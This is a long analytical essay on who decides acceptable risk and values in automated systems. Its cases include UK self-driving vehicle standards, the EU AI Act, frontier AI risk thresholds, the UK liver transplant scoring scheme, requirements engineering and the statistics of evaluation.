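The draft covers how risk is distributed mainly in its explanation of the sixth principle, which says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a town has 100 serious injuries a year, 80 to people in cars and 20 to cyclists. After self-driving vehicles arrive, the figures are 50 and 24. The total has fallen by 26 per cent, but cyclists are 20 per cent more likely to be seriously injured. The draft doesn't explain what an increase must be proportionate to. If it is the benefit to everyone, four more injured cyclists may be acceptable because 30 fewer people in cars are injured. If it is the benefit to cyclists themselves, no increase is acceptable. Elsewhere in the consultation, the department takes the stricter position that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's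 safety.

The law firm Stewarts wanted stronger wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that vehicles would only have to "seek" to minimise risk. They also think being "considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists sounds like a weaker duty than careful and competent driving.

### What the public was willing to accept

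Before it wrote the draft, the Department for Transport received 80 responses to a call for evidence in 2025, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 11 road safety and road user groups, nine insurance organisations and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group responded, although the seventh principle mentions disabled people among those at greater risk. Some respondents objected to using human drivers as the benchmark, because passengers expect trains and aircraft to be much safer than cars. A few wanted more democratic scrutiny of how the government would use the principles.

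The department also paid for six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They questioned experts, discussed driving scenarios and compared kinds of safety evidence. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the proportion who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

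The participants still disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. One thought the vehicles should be better than the top 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers already met the description. People accepted the benchmark only when they understood that it was higher than average. The organisers had shown them a chart that presented it as a "golden standard", and the report recommends making clear that it refers to the very best drivers. The consultation, however, describes careful and competent driving only as better than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A vehicle could therefore meet the consultation's description and still fall short of what the participants thought they were endorsing.

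The researchers recognised that the workshops were too small to show what the country thinks, but the results suggest how people would divide responsibility between the government and experts. Participants wanted the government to set the standard, and they distrusted safety claims from manufacturers. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. They were happy for experts to examine the vehicles, but this doesn't mean they wanted experts to decide how safe the vehicles must be.

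A survey by DG Cities, one of the organisations that ran the workshops, suggests that people might want self-driving vehicles to be safer than the Act's minimum. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 37 per cent of respondents would use a self-driving vehicle that was as safe as a competent and careful driver. The figure rose to 57 per cent for a slightly safer vehicle and about 75 per cent for a much safer one. They answered as possible passengers, who can decline the ride, but cyclists can't choose whether to share the road with these vehicles.

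### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the version of the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) presented to Parliament. The trade association techUK supported the proposed standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, but asked for more guidance. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* says the department will analyse the responses, and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Experts have supplied much of the content, but ministers and Parliament will decide whether to adopt it.

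Local politicians also want a say. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers congestion, accessibility and job losses as well as road danger. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) welcomes the committee's call for more local democratic accountability and complains that central government is dictating the timetable. The ten principles are not designed to settle issues such as congestion or jobs, so a vehicle could meet all ten and still be unwelcome in London.

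Events in the United States show why a good average may not satisfy a regulator. The June consultation cited research by Waymo, a self-driving car company, which found that over 56.7 million miles its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from motorways after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. It is defensible to trust the average, and also to act on the incidents, since fewer injuries to pedestrians elsewhere do little to protect workers in a construction zone.

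### Who judges residual risk under the EU's AI Act?

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act deals with tolerable risk in "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give users the information they need. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

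The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is tolerable, but its duties fall on the provider, so the provider judges first. For most of the listed uses, including public benefits, the provider also checks its own compliance without an outside body. Public authorities can investigate later and order changes, but by then people may already be using the system.

Suppose a company sells the benefits office a model that wrongly flags 14 per cent of applicants. Article 9 requires the company to look for ways to reduce that figure and to consider the effects on vulnerable groups. If the company cannot reduce it, it must still decide whether 14 per cent is acceptable, although it gains from the sale and the applicants bear the harm. Amsterdam's officials had to answer to a city council for a similar judgement about Smart Check, whereas a company answers mainly to its customers and, if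 something goes wrong, to a regulator or a court.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, mostly use *capability thresholds*. These are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards, withhold a model or stop development. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Engineers can test for these abilities before anyone gets hurt, which is useful when there are no accident records from which to estimate the probability of harm.

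But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability is only a proxy for risk. Suppose a model crosses the threshold and 100 people a year try to misuse it. Safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and each of the rest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. We would then expect one disaster every 1,000 years. If 10,000 people a year try, we would expect one every ten years. The model has crossed the same threshold in both cases, so we can't tell from the threshold which of the two risks the developer would tolerate.

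Some developers describe the harm they have in mind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition gives a severity, but a risk tolerance also needs a probability. Developers tend to assess one kind of risk at a time. If a company accepted five independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one happening that year would be about 1 in 200. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often have no criteria for judging this combined risk.

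Many developers also use *marginal risk*, the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline. This measure is sensible for many decisions, since withholding a model does little good if everyone can already get the same help from a library. The British standard for self-driving vehicles is also comparative, but its baseline is a careful and competent human driver, so the baseline level of risk doesn't rise each time a company releases a car.

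A frontier AI model's marginal risk may be measured against human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one. If each company accepts up to 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest model already available, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every release stayed within the 10 per cent limit. Without a limit on absolute risk, this increase could continue indefinitely.

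*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review by researchers including members of SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and companies generally failed to define a quantitative risk tolerance. The review also gave credit for consulting the public or regulators when setting a tolerance, and for justifying any departure from the norms of other industries. A company could score well on these criteria and still choose a level of risk that many people reject, but outsiders would at least know what level it had chosen and whom it had consulted.

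Since then, Anthropic has made its commitment to pause development more conditional. Its earlier policy promised a pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. But the change also makes the risk Anthropic will accept depend partly on what its competitors do, so the people exposed to that risk have no fixed limit to rely on.

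Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, so companies don't set that limit themselves. On AI, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* reports the British prime minister's view that elected governments must shape the technology's future and that independent experts should check how developers manage risk. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails", but none of them specifies a tolerable level of harm.

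### What would show that experts are enough

One test would be to give separate panels of engineers, insurers, cyclists and wheelchair users the same evidence and ask each to set a limit on risk. If the panels chose similar limits, it would matter little which of them wrote the standard. If they agreed on how many injuries a vehicle would cause but still chose different limits, more engineering evidence probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The British workshops came close to this test, but participants discussed a benchmark that Parliament had already chosen.

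How a system performs in use would provide another test. The Secretary of State must report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform. If the reports separate drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and each group still accepts the standard after seeing its own figures, the experts will have judged society's values well. If cyclists withdraw their support on learning that their injuries have risen while everyone else's have fallen, their acceptance of the standard will have depended on not knowing how it affected them.

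Even if panels agreed on a limit, that wouldn't give a company the authority to impose it. A public body would still have to adopt the limit and be able to change it. Britain has a way to do this for self-driving vehicles. Before Parliament votes, Britain could follow the workshop researchers' advice to test the wording on a representative sample. It could then ask cyclists and pedestrians what increase in their own risk they would call disproportionate.

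## Can requirements be written before the values are agreed?

Engineers can't program a car to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to cyclists until someone decides what counts as disproportionate. Few projects wait for such decisions. Engineers write a requirement precise enough to build from, and people keep arguing about the values while the system is in use.

Writing requirements before the values are agreed has advantages, because people often discover what they disagree about only when they see an exact proposal, and some disagreements never end. British hospitals, for example, have a national scheme for sharing donated livers even though people still disagree about the fairest way to do it.

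### What a requirement has to do

In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated what people want from what a machine does. A *requirement* states what should be true in the world once the system is in use. A *specification* states how the machine must behave. The machine controls only a small part of the world, so engineers also need assumptions about the rest. They have to show that the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement:

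K, S ⊢ R.

K is what the engineers know or assume about the world, S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from K and S.

Suppose a benefits office requires that nobody lose a payment without a chance to object. It specifies that the software must post a letter and wait 14 days before stopping the payment. This meets the requirement only if letters reach people in time for them to reply. That assumption is false for an applicant who has just become homeless, so the applicant can lose the payment without a chance to object even if the software follows the specification exactly.

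The office can test the assumption by counting the letters that come back. The count cannot show whether a chance to object is enough or whether payments should continue until a hearing. Engineers could write a specification for either policy and prove that it works.

### When data replace the specification

With machine learning, nobody writes most of the specification. Engineers choose a target variable and training data, and an algorithm finds a rule that predicts the target well on those data. The engineers then need two more assumptions in K: that future cases will resemble the training data, and that predicting the target well means meeting the requirement. Both are easy to overlook because a project can go ahead without anyone writing them down.

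Narayanan, Wang and colleagues found this problem in the British liver scheme, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Public descriptions of the scheme prominently list its inputs, which are facts about donors and patients. Narayanan and colleagues think the target variable often matters more for fairness, and that people who look for discrimination only in the inputs will miss it.

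### Why the liver score stops at five years

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which oversees transplants in the UK, launched the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients according to need. On its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHSBT lists the expected results of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

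When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to predict how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. But the calculation covers only the next five years, so a patient who would live for 40 years after the operation counts the same as one who would live for exactly five. The developers chose five years because longer records were not readily available.

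This specification meets the requirement of more life-years only on the assumption that whoever gains most over five years also gains most over a lifetime. A patient group challenged that assumption through official channels in 2015. It made the arithmetical point that the cap underestimates what younger patients gain. It also argued that long waits do particular damage to young people's careers and families, and that these patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives", which is a claim about what matters. The scheme went ahead with the cap.

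Another assumption, that the predictions were sound, was wrong for people with liver cancer. The score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, not counting a suspension for Covid-19. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, which may explain the mistake and why it took so long to find.

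NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates on 4 October 2022, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. In May 2023, after two committees had discussed the change, it also set one factor (whether the patient was already in hospital) to zero, but kept the five-year cap.

### What the score measures in practice

In 2024, researchers modelled the score using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, and calculated median predictions for two age groups.

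| | Aged 60 or older | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. (The median scores differ slightly from these figures because a median of differences need not equal the difference between medians.) Of the 624-day gap between the groups, 598 days come from survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival with one. Most patients live at least five years after a transplant, so the cap makes their predicted survival after one almost the same. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its supporters had promoted it because it would also account for survival after the operation.

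The two groups were equally ill by the UK's older measure of severity, which uses blood tests. Their median score was 56. Some older patients could expect an offer with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a score above 60.

A longer horizon could reverse the order. Suppose an older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a younger patient would live 2.4 years without one and 30 years with one. The lifetimes with a transplant are invented, but those without one are close to the medians above.

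| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | Older |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 | Older |
| 15 | 11.3 | 12.6 | Younger |
| Whole lifetime | 11.3 | 27.6 | Younger |

Doubling the horizon to ten years does not change which patient comes first. If both patients would outlive the horizon with a transplant, the one who would die sooner without a transplant comes first. The order changes at 13.7 years, which is the 12 years the older patient would live with a transplant plus the 1.7 years by which the younger patient would outlive the older one without a transplant. A committee that extended the horizon as a compromise might therefore have little effect on who gets a liver.

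### The case for the scheme

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the developers chose the score. The developers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using a separate set of patients, they simulated offering livers by each model alone and by both combined, and compared deaths on the list and years of life. The combined score performed best.

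In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients survived longer after joining the list than before the change. Survival after transplant did not get worse. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates evened out across ages. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait would call this a success.

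Later results are less clear. According to NHSBT's October 2025 review, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme began. Since then the share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year, and the pandemic disrupted part of that period. The scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones, so Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the early improvement came from sending livers to regions with many very sick patients. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the score.

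### Urgency, life-years or a fair chance

The score counted cancer as a sign of longer survival, which was a technical error. Nobody wanted that result, and statisticians could correct it without asking anyone about fairness.

The cap is also partly a technical error. If the aim is to maximise life-years, leaving out every year after the fifth treats those years as worthless. Even a rough estimate based on ordinary life expectancy would probably be more accurate. Better data could bring the score closer to the aim, but they can't show that life-years should be the aim.

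According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the NHS considered three aims. Under *need*, the sickest patients go first. Under *utility*, livers go to the people who will live longest after a transplant. Under *benefit*, they go to the people whose lives a transplant will extend the most. The NHS chose benefit. Of the two hypothetical patients, need favours the older one, while utility and lifetime benefit favour the younger. Benefit with a five-year cap favours the older patient, so the scheme can make the same choice as a need-based scheme even though its managers describe it as based on benefit.

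Helping the sickest first can also produce more years of life. Suppose a second liver will arrive in a year. If the older patient gets the first liver, the younger patient survives to get the second, and they live a combined 43 years. If the younger patient gets the first, the older one dies before the second arrives, and they live a combined 30.7 years. But if another very sick patient joins the list before each new liver arrives, the younger patient may never get one. Analysts can simulate how often this happens, but they can't calculate how many deaths among younger patients would be acceptable to prevent deaths among older ones.

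Giving patients fair chances is another aim in allocating livers. The British Liver Trust says that time spent waiting usually doesn't count because research shows that counting it doesn't help with need, utility or benefit. That is a good reason only if those are the only aims. Someone who thinks a long wait gives a patient a claim to the next liver has a different aim, which the research doesn't address.

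The scheme already makes some room for this view. When it matches livers to non-urgent patients, it randomly sets aside about one in ten for people with rarer liver problems and ranks those people by waiting time. Somebody had to choose that share. Narayanan and colleagues mention a similar option for age, which is to keep the score but require that recipients' ages roughly match what society considers fair.

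### The 2025 review

The *Financial Times* brought the age problem to wide attention in November 2023, as Narayanan and colleagues recount. The newspaper reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found out about the score by accident. Her doctors couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal.

NHSBT reviewed the scheme and, from March 2025, surveyed patients and their families. Seven patient organisations replied jointly in April in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked NHSBT to count survival beyond five years, now that more data existed, and to consider quality of life, which a score based only on survival leaves out. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, described making a plan to end their life after two years of waiting.

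The charity PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties, so its members have a particular interest in the age problem. *NLOS*, the charity's response to a late draft of the review, describes the draft's main recommendations. The draft proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, and said that age should not count as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended clearer objectives, an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores.

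The draft would therefore change the aim as well as the calculation. But "need" is still open to interpretation. If it means how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant, the older group in the Edinburgh data would still come first, at 263 days against 861 for the younger group. If it means severity on blood tests, the two groups rank equally. Adding quality of life would help some patients who have distressing symptoms but are not close to death, but PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting.

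By December 2025 the committee had finished the review and NHSBT had appointed two people to lead the changes (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). The changes may be slow to carry out. PSC Support cites the draft's finding that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

### Goals that are met well enough

Requirements engineers handle conflicting goals with methods such as the *goal model*, a diagram that breaks each goal into smaller ones and shows which design choices help or hurt which goals. John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon (1992) developed a version for goals such as security and ease of use, which a system can meet to varying degrees. They borrowed Herbert Simon's word *satisfice* for meeting such a goal well enough.

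People can sometimes agree on requirements while they still disagree about values. Suppose one group cares most about deaths on the waiting list and another about equal waiting times. Both could accept a scheme in which at most 8 per cent of patients die within a year and no age group waits more than twice as long as another. If a design keeps deaths to 7.5 per cent and no age group waits more than 1.8 times as long as another, they can adopt it without deciding which goal matters more. But if 9 per cent of patients die under the best design that meets the limit on waiting, they have to choose which limit to relax, which revives the original disagreement.

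Engineers can ask people to set priorities. Joachim Karlsson and Kevin Ryan (1997) had people compare requirements in pairs and turned their answers into weights. If patients consider urgency three times as important as life-years and surgeons say the reverse, urgency gets 75 per cent of the weight from patients and 25 per cent from surgeons. The average is 50 per cent, which neither group chose. In Barry Boehm's WinWin method, participants list the results they each want and negotiate over the conflicts. This may reveal a solution that averaging would not, but it accounts only for the people who take part.

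### Finding conflicts by machine

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) use software to find conflicts between rules. Their method translates a goal model into rules written in SLEEC, a language named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions and deadlines. The software checks whether a rule can ever apply without breaking another, and whether two rules conflict in a particular situation. For example, one rule may require a device to alert a carer when a patient is at high risk, while another forbids the alert because the patient has asked for privacy.

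The researchers tried the method on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The program found a conflict that arises when a patient reduces their consent while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent requires tracking to stop, but the monitoring goal requires it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer negotiated a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function, so they agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

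The program succeeded in finding a clash that the engineers could fix before anyone used the system. But the researchers list no patient among the negotiators, and they removed the rule that limited tracking. A patient might be content with anonymous data or might want the sensors off. The method also treats safety as a "hard" constraint that can't give way, and privacy and autonomy as "soft" values open to compromise, so whoever sorts the values into these groups decides much of the negotiation in advance.

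*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) looks for conflicts between people's values instead of between rules. The method covers requirements for monitoring humans, such as tracking workers near dangerous robots. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, and each person concerned assigns it one of 56 values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz placed similar values close together on a map and opposed ones far apart. The software turns the distance between two people's values into a score from 0 to 1. A worker who chooses freedom and a manager who chooses authority get 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores.

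Pfister and colleagues tested the restricted English on 84 requirements not used to develop it. It fully captured 66, partly captured 15 and failed on three. They also surveyed 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, and 16 thought the conflict tool could be useful. Neither result shows whether high scores correspond to real disputes, and Pfister and colleagues call for studies in real projects to find out. They leave people to resolve any conflicts the tool finds, and they warn that a low score doesn't mean there is no conflict.

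In the liver case, an older patient and a younger one might both choose "health", which would give a conflict score of 0 even though they need the same liver. The tool compares the kinds of things people value, so it can miss disputes over who gets them.

### Keeping a record of value decisions

One participant in the HM-Req survey wanted the tool to record when a team accepts a conflict and why. A project could do this for every important value decision. The people affected can help identify these decisions through Dobbe and colleagues' sociotechnical specification, and an STPA list of losses shows what is at stake. In 2018, a record of the liver scheme's five-year cap might have looked like this.

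| What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Count five years of survival, because longer records are not readily available |
| Who decided | The managers who approved the cap and the committee that advised them |
| Who is likely to lose | Younger adults, who gain most of their extra years after the fifth |
| Dissent | A patient group's objection in 2015, with the reply |
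| What triggers revision | Ten-year records become available, or younger adults wait twice as long as equally ill older ones |
| Who must act | A named manager, within six months |

Writing this down would have required someone to answer the 2015 objection and to notice when the reason for the cap no longer applied, but it wouldn't have required agreement about the value of a young person's life. Narayanan and colleagues point out that even when the developers discussed the cap as a limitation in 2024, they did not mention its effect on younger patients.

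Without agreement on what should trigger a review, changes to the rules may depend on who can attract attention. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for adult donor hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rules had placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older, and children were waiting five times as long. The change followed pressure from doctors and families. If the rules had set a limit on the difference in waiting times, exceeding it could have triggered a review without a campaign.

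A trigger is useful only if someone has the money and authority to act on it, as the five-year backlog of agreed liver changes shows. Some changes should also be easy to reverse. In September 2019, an untested change to the liver scheme, introduced by accident alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes, altered which patients appeared on the list for an offer. NHSBT removed it after eight days.

A team can record a disagreement without resolving it, and it needs records only for choices that leave some group worse off. Keeping these records can slow a project down, and delay can also harm people, as it did in the reform of American kidney allocation. But if a project has 20 such choices and each record takes three hours, the total is 60 hours. Consulting the people affected takes much longer, so a team might reserve it for choices that would do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

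The more serious danger is that teams will complete the records as a formality. A team under pressure may choose the target variable first and fill in the form afterwards, entering "some users" as the group that loses and "none" under dissent. Managers may then treat the completed form as proof that the choice was fair.

A trial could test both objections. A large public agency could randomly assign similar projects to keep records or work as usual, then compare how long the projects take, how many decisions change before launch and how quickly staff correct known harms. It could also ask people affected by each system to find out who made a particular choice and how to challenge it. If keeping records made projects take longer but didn't lead to more changed decisions or faster corrections, the critics would be right.

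## Can an evaluation show that a system is acceptable?

Suppose the benefits office has written its requirements, recorded its value decisions and built its model. An independent evaluator tests the model on past applications and estimates a 95 per cent chance that it keeps wrongful investigations below the office's limit. The director wants to know whether she can start using the model.

The evaluator understands the tests better than the director does, gains nothing from the launch and can hold every model to the same standard. She therefore seems well placed to say whether the system is acceptable, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can answer such a question without making a value judgement.

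### Reporting a result and accepting it

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) implies that an evaluation can't show by itself that a system is acceptable. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

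Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded instead that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist reports only the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the harm a mistake could do.

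Jeffrey's advice suits the benefits office. If the office uses the model only to decide which files to read first, wrongly trusting it might be twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it. By the cost rule, the director should use it if the chance that it meets the limit is above 67 per cent. If the model stops payments automatically, wrongly trusting it might be 99 times as bad, and the chance would have to be above 99 per cent. The evaluator's 95 per cent is enough for the first use but not for the second, so a certificate with only the word "safe" on it would mislead her about one of them.

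Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view had great difficulties. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. An adviser who has to sum up a result as "likely" or "very likely" must consider whether overstating or understating the probability would do more harm.

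AI researchers often publish results without knowing who will use them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition to predict people's life outcomes, in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss more effective policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

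Evaluators can therefore leave the final verdict to someone else, but they can't avoid every value judgement. To estimate a probability, they have to choose what counts as harm, which cases to test and when to stop testing. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that refers to consequences for "something that humans value", so a risk estimate depends on which valued things the evaluator includes. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. An evaluator can follow both philosophers by reporting the probability together with the choices behind it.

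### Verification and validation

A system can pass verification against its specification and still fail validation in its real setting. Suppose an audit finds that the benefits office's software posted a letter and waited 14 days in all 10,000 cases where it stopped a payment. The software passes verification. But if 300 of the letters came back undelivered, the system fails validation, because up to 300 people lost a payment without a chance to object, which is what the office wanted to prevent.

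Verification can be almost entirely technical, because the specification supplies the standard. For validation, the standard has to come from somewhere else, and people may not agree on one. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond based on a 2023 workshop, lists several possible meanings of a "safe" AI system, including one that causes no harm, one that does more good than harm, and one that causes less harm than the system it replaces. Suppose the office's model would wrongly investigate 90 people a year and its caseworkers would wrongly investigate 120. The model is unsafe by the first definition and safe by the third. Whether it is safe by the second depends on how much good a correct investigation does. The evaluator could not determine which definition to use by testing the model further.

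### What a test measures

Evaluators also have to show that a test has *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea from the social sciences to computing. Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending directly, so researchers infer it from observable data such as pupils' test results or arrests. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for.

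A measurement also needs *reliability*, meaning it gives similar results when the thing being measured hasn't changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next in a system based on his pupils' results. His teaching probably hadn't changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods that started on the day they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have found this by checking whether a claimant's calculated income stayed the same when the month started on a different day.

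Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply these ideas to systems that produce text or images. They want evaluators to explicitly define a broad idea before choosing instruments, such as human annotators or software, to measure it. They find that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition.

Their main example is a test for text that demeans social groups. The evaluators must first choose the groups, which might be women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they choose patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of a group may want to add other patterns. Some disabled people, for instance, might object to a chatbot that keeps calling them "inspirational".

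Suppose evaluators find these patterns in 1,000 responses from each of two chatbots.

| What the evaluators count | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to animals | 4 | 20 |
| Disabled people called "inspirational" | 60 | 5 |
| Both, added together | 64 | 25 |

Chatbot A looks better if the test counts only comparisons to animals, and B looks better if it also counts uses of "inspirational". Adding the two counts treats one use of "inspirational" and one comparison to an animal as equally bad. If a comparison to an animal is more than about 3.4 times as bad, A looks better again. The evaluators must choose the patterns and their weights before they can score either chatbot.

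Wallach and colleagues think that writing the definition down separately lets people without technical training argue about it. They also list seven ways to question a test's validity, which are given below with what each might reveal about the test for demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and results look reasonable? | The definition leaves out common slurs |
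| Content | Does the test cover the right things and combine them correctly? | A software bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with other sound tests of the same thing? | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from tests of other things? | The score rises with any hostile text |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts outside the test? | Scores are no higher when users have mentioned the groups |
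| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers already know? | Demeaning text often causes complaints, but the scores have no connection with complaints |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter based on the test blocks disabled users who want help writing about their lives |

Statistics can help with most of these questions, but comparing one test with another is useful only if the other test is sound. Evaluators sometimes use one language model to grade another's answers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice with the same framework. If two grading models share a blind spot, their agreement is weak evidence that their grades are correct.

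To establish consequential validity, someone must also decide whether the consequences of using the test are acceptable. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, although important decisions need stronger evidence. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the test itself as well.

### What a clean record can show

Once people have agreed on what counts as a failure, statistics can limit how often failures are likely to happen. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

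(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If she sees one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

She also has to choose the confidence level. At 99 per cent, she would need about 46,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. A strict test will also reject some good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses has half the failure rate the limit allows, but a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. More trials reduce this problem but delay a system that may be useful.

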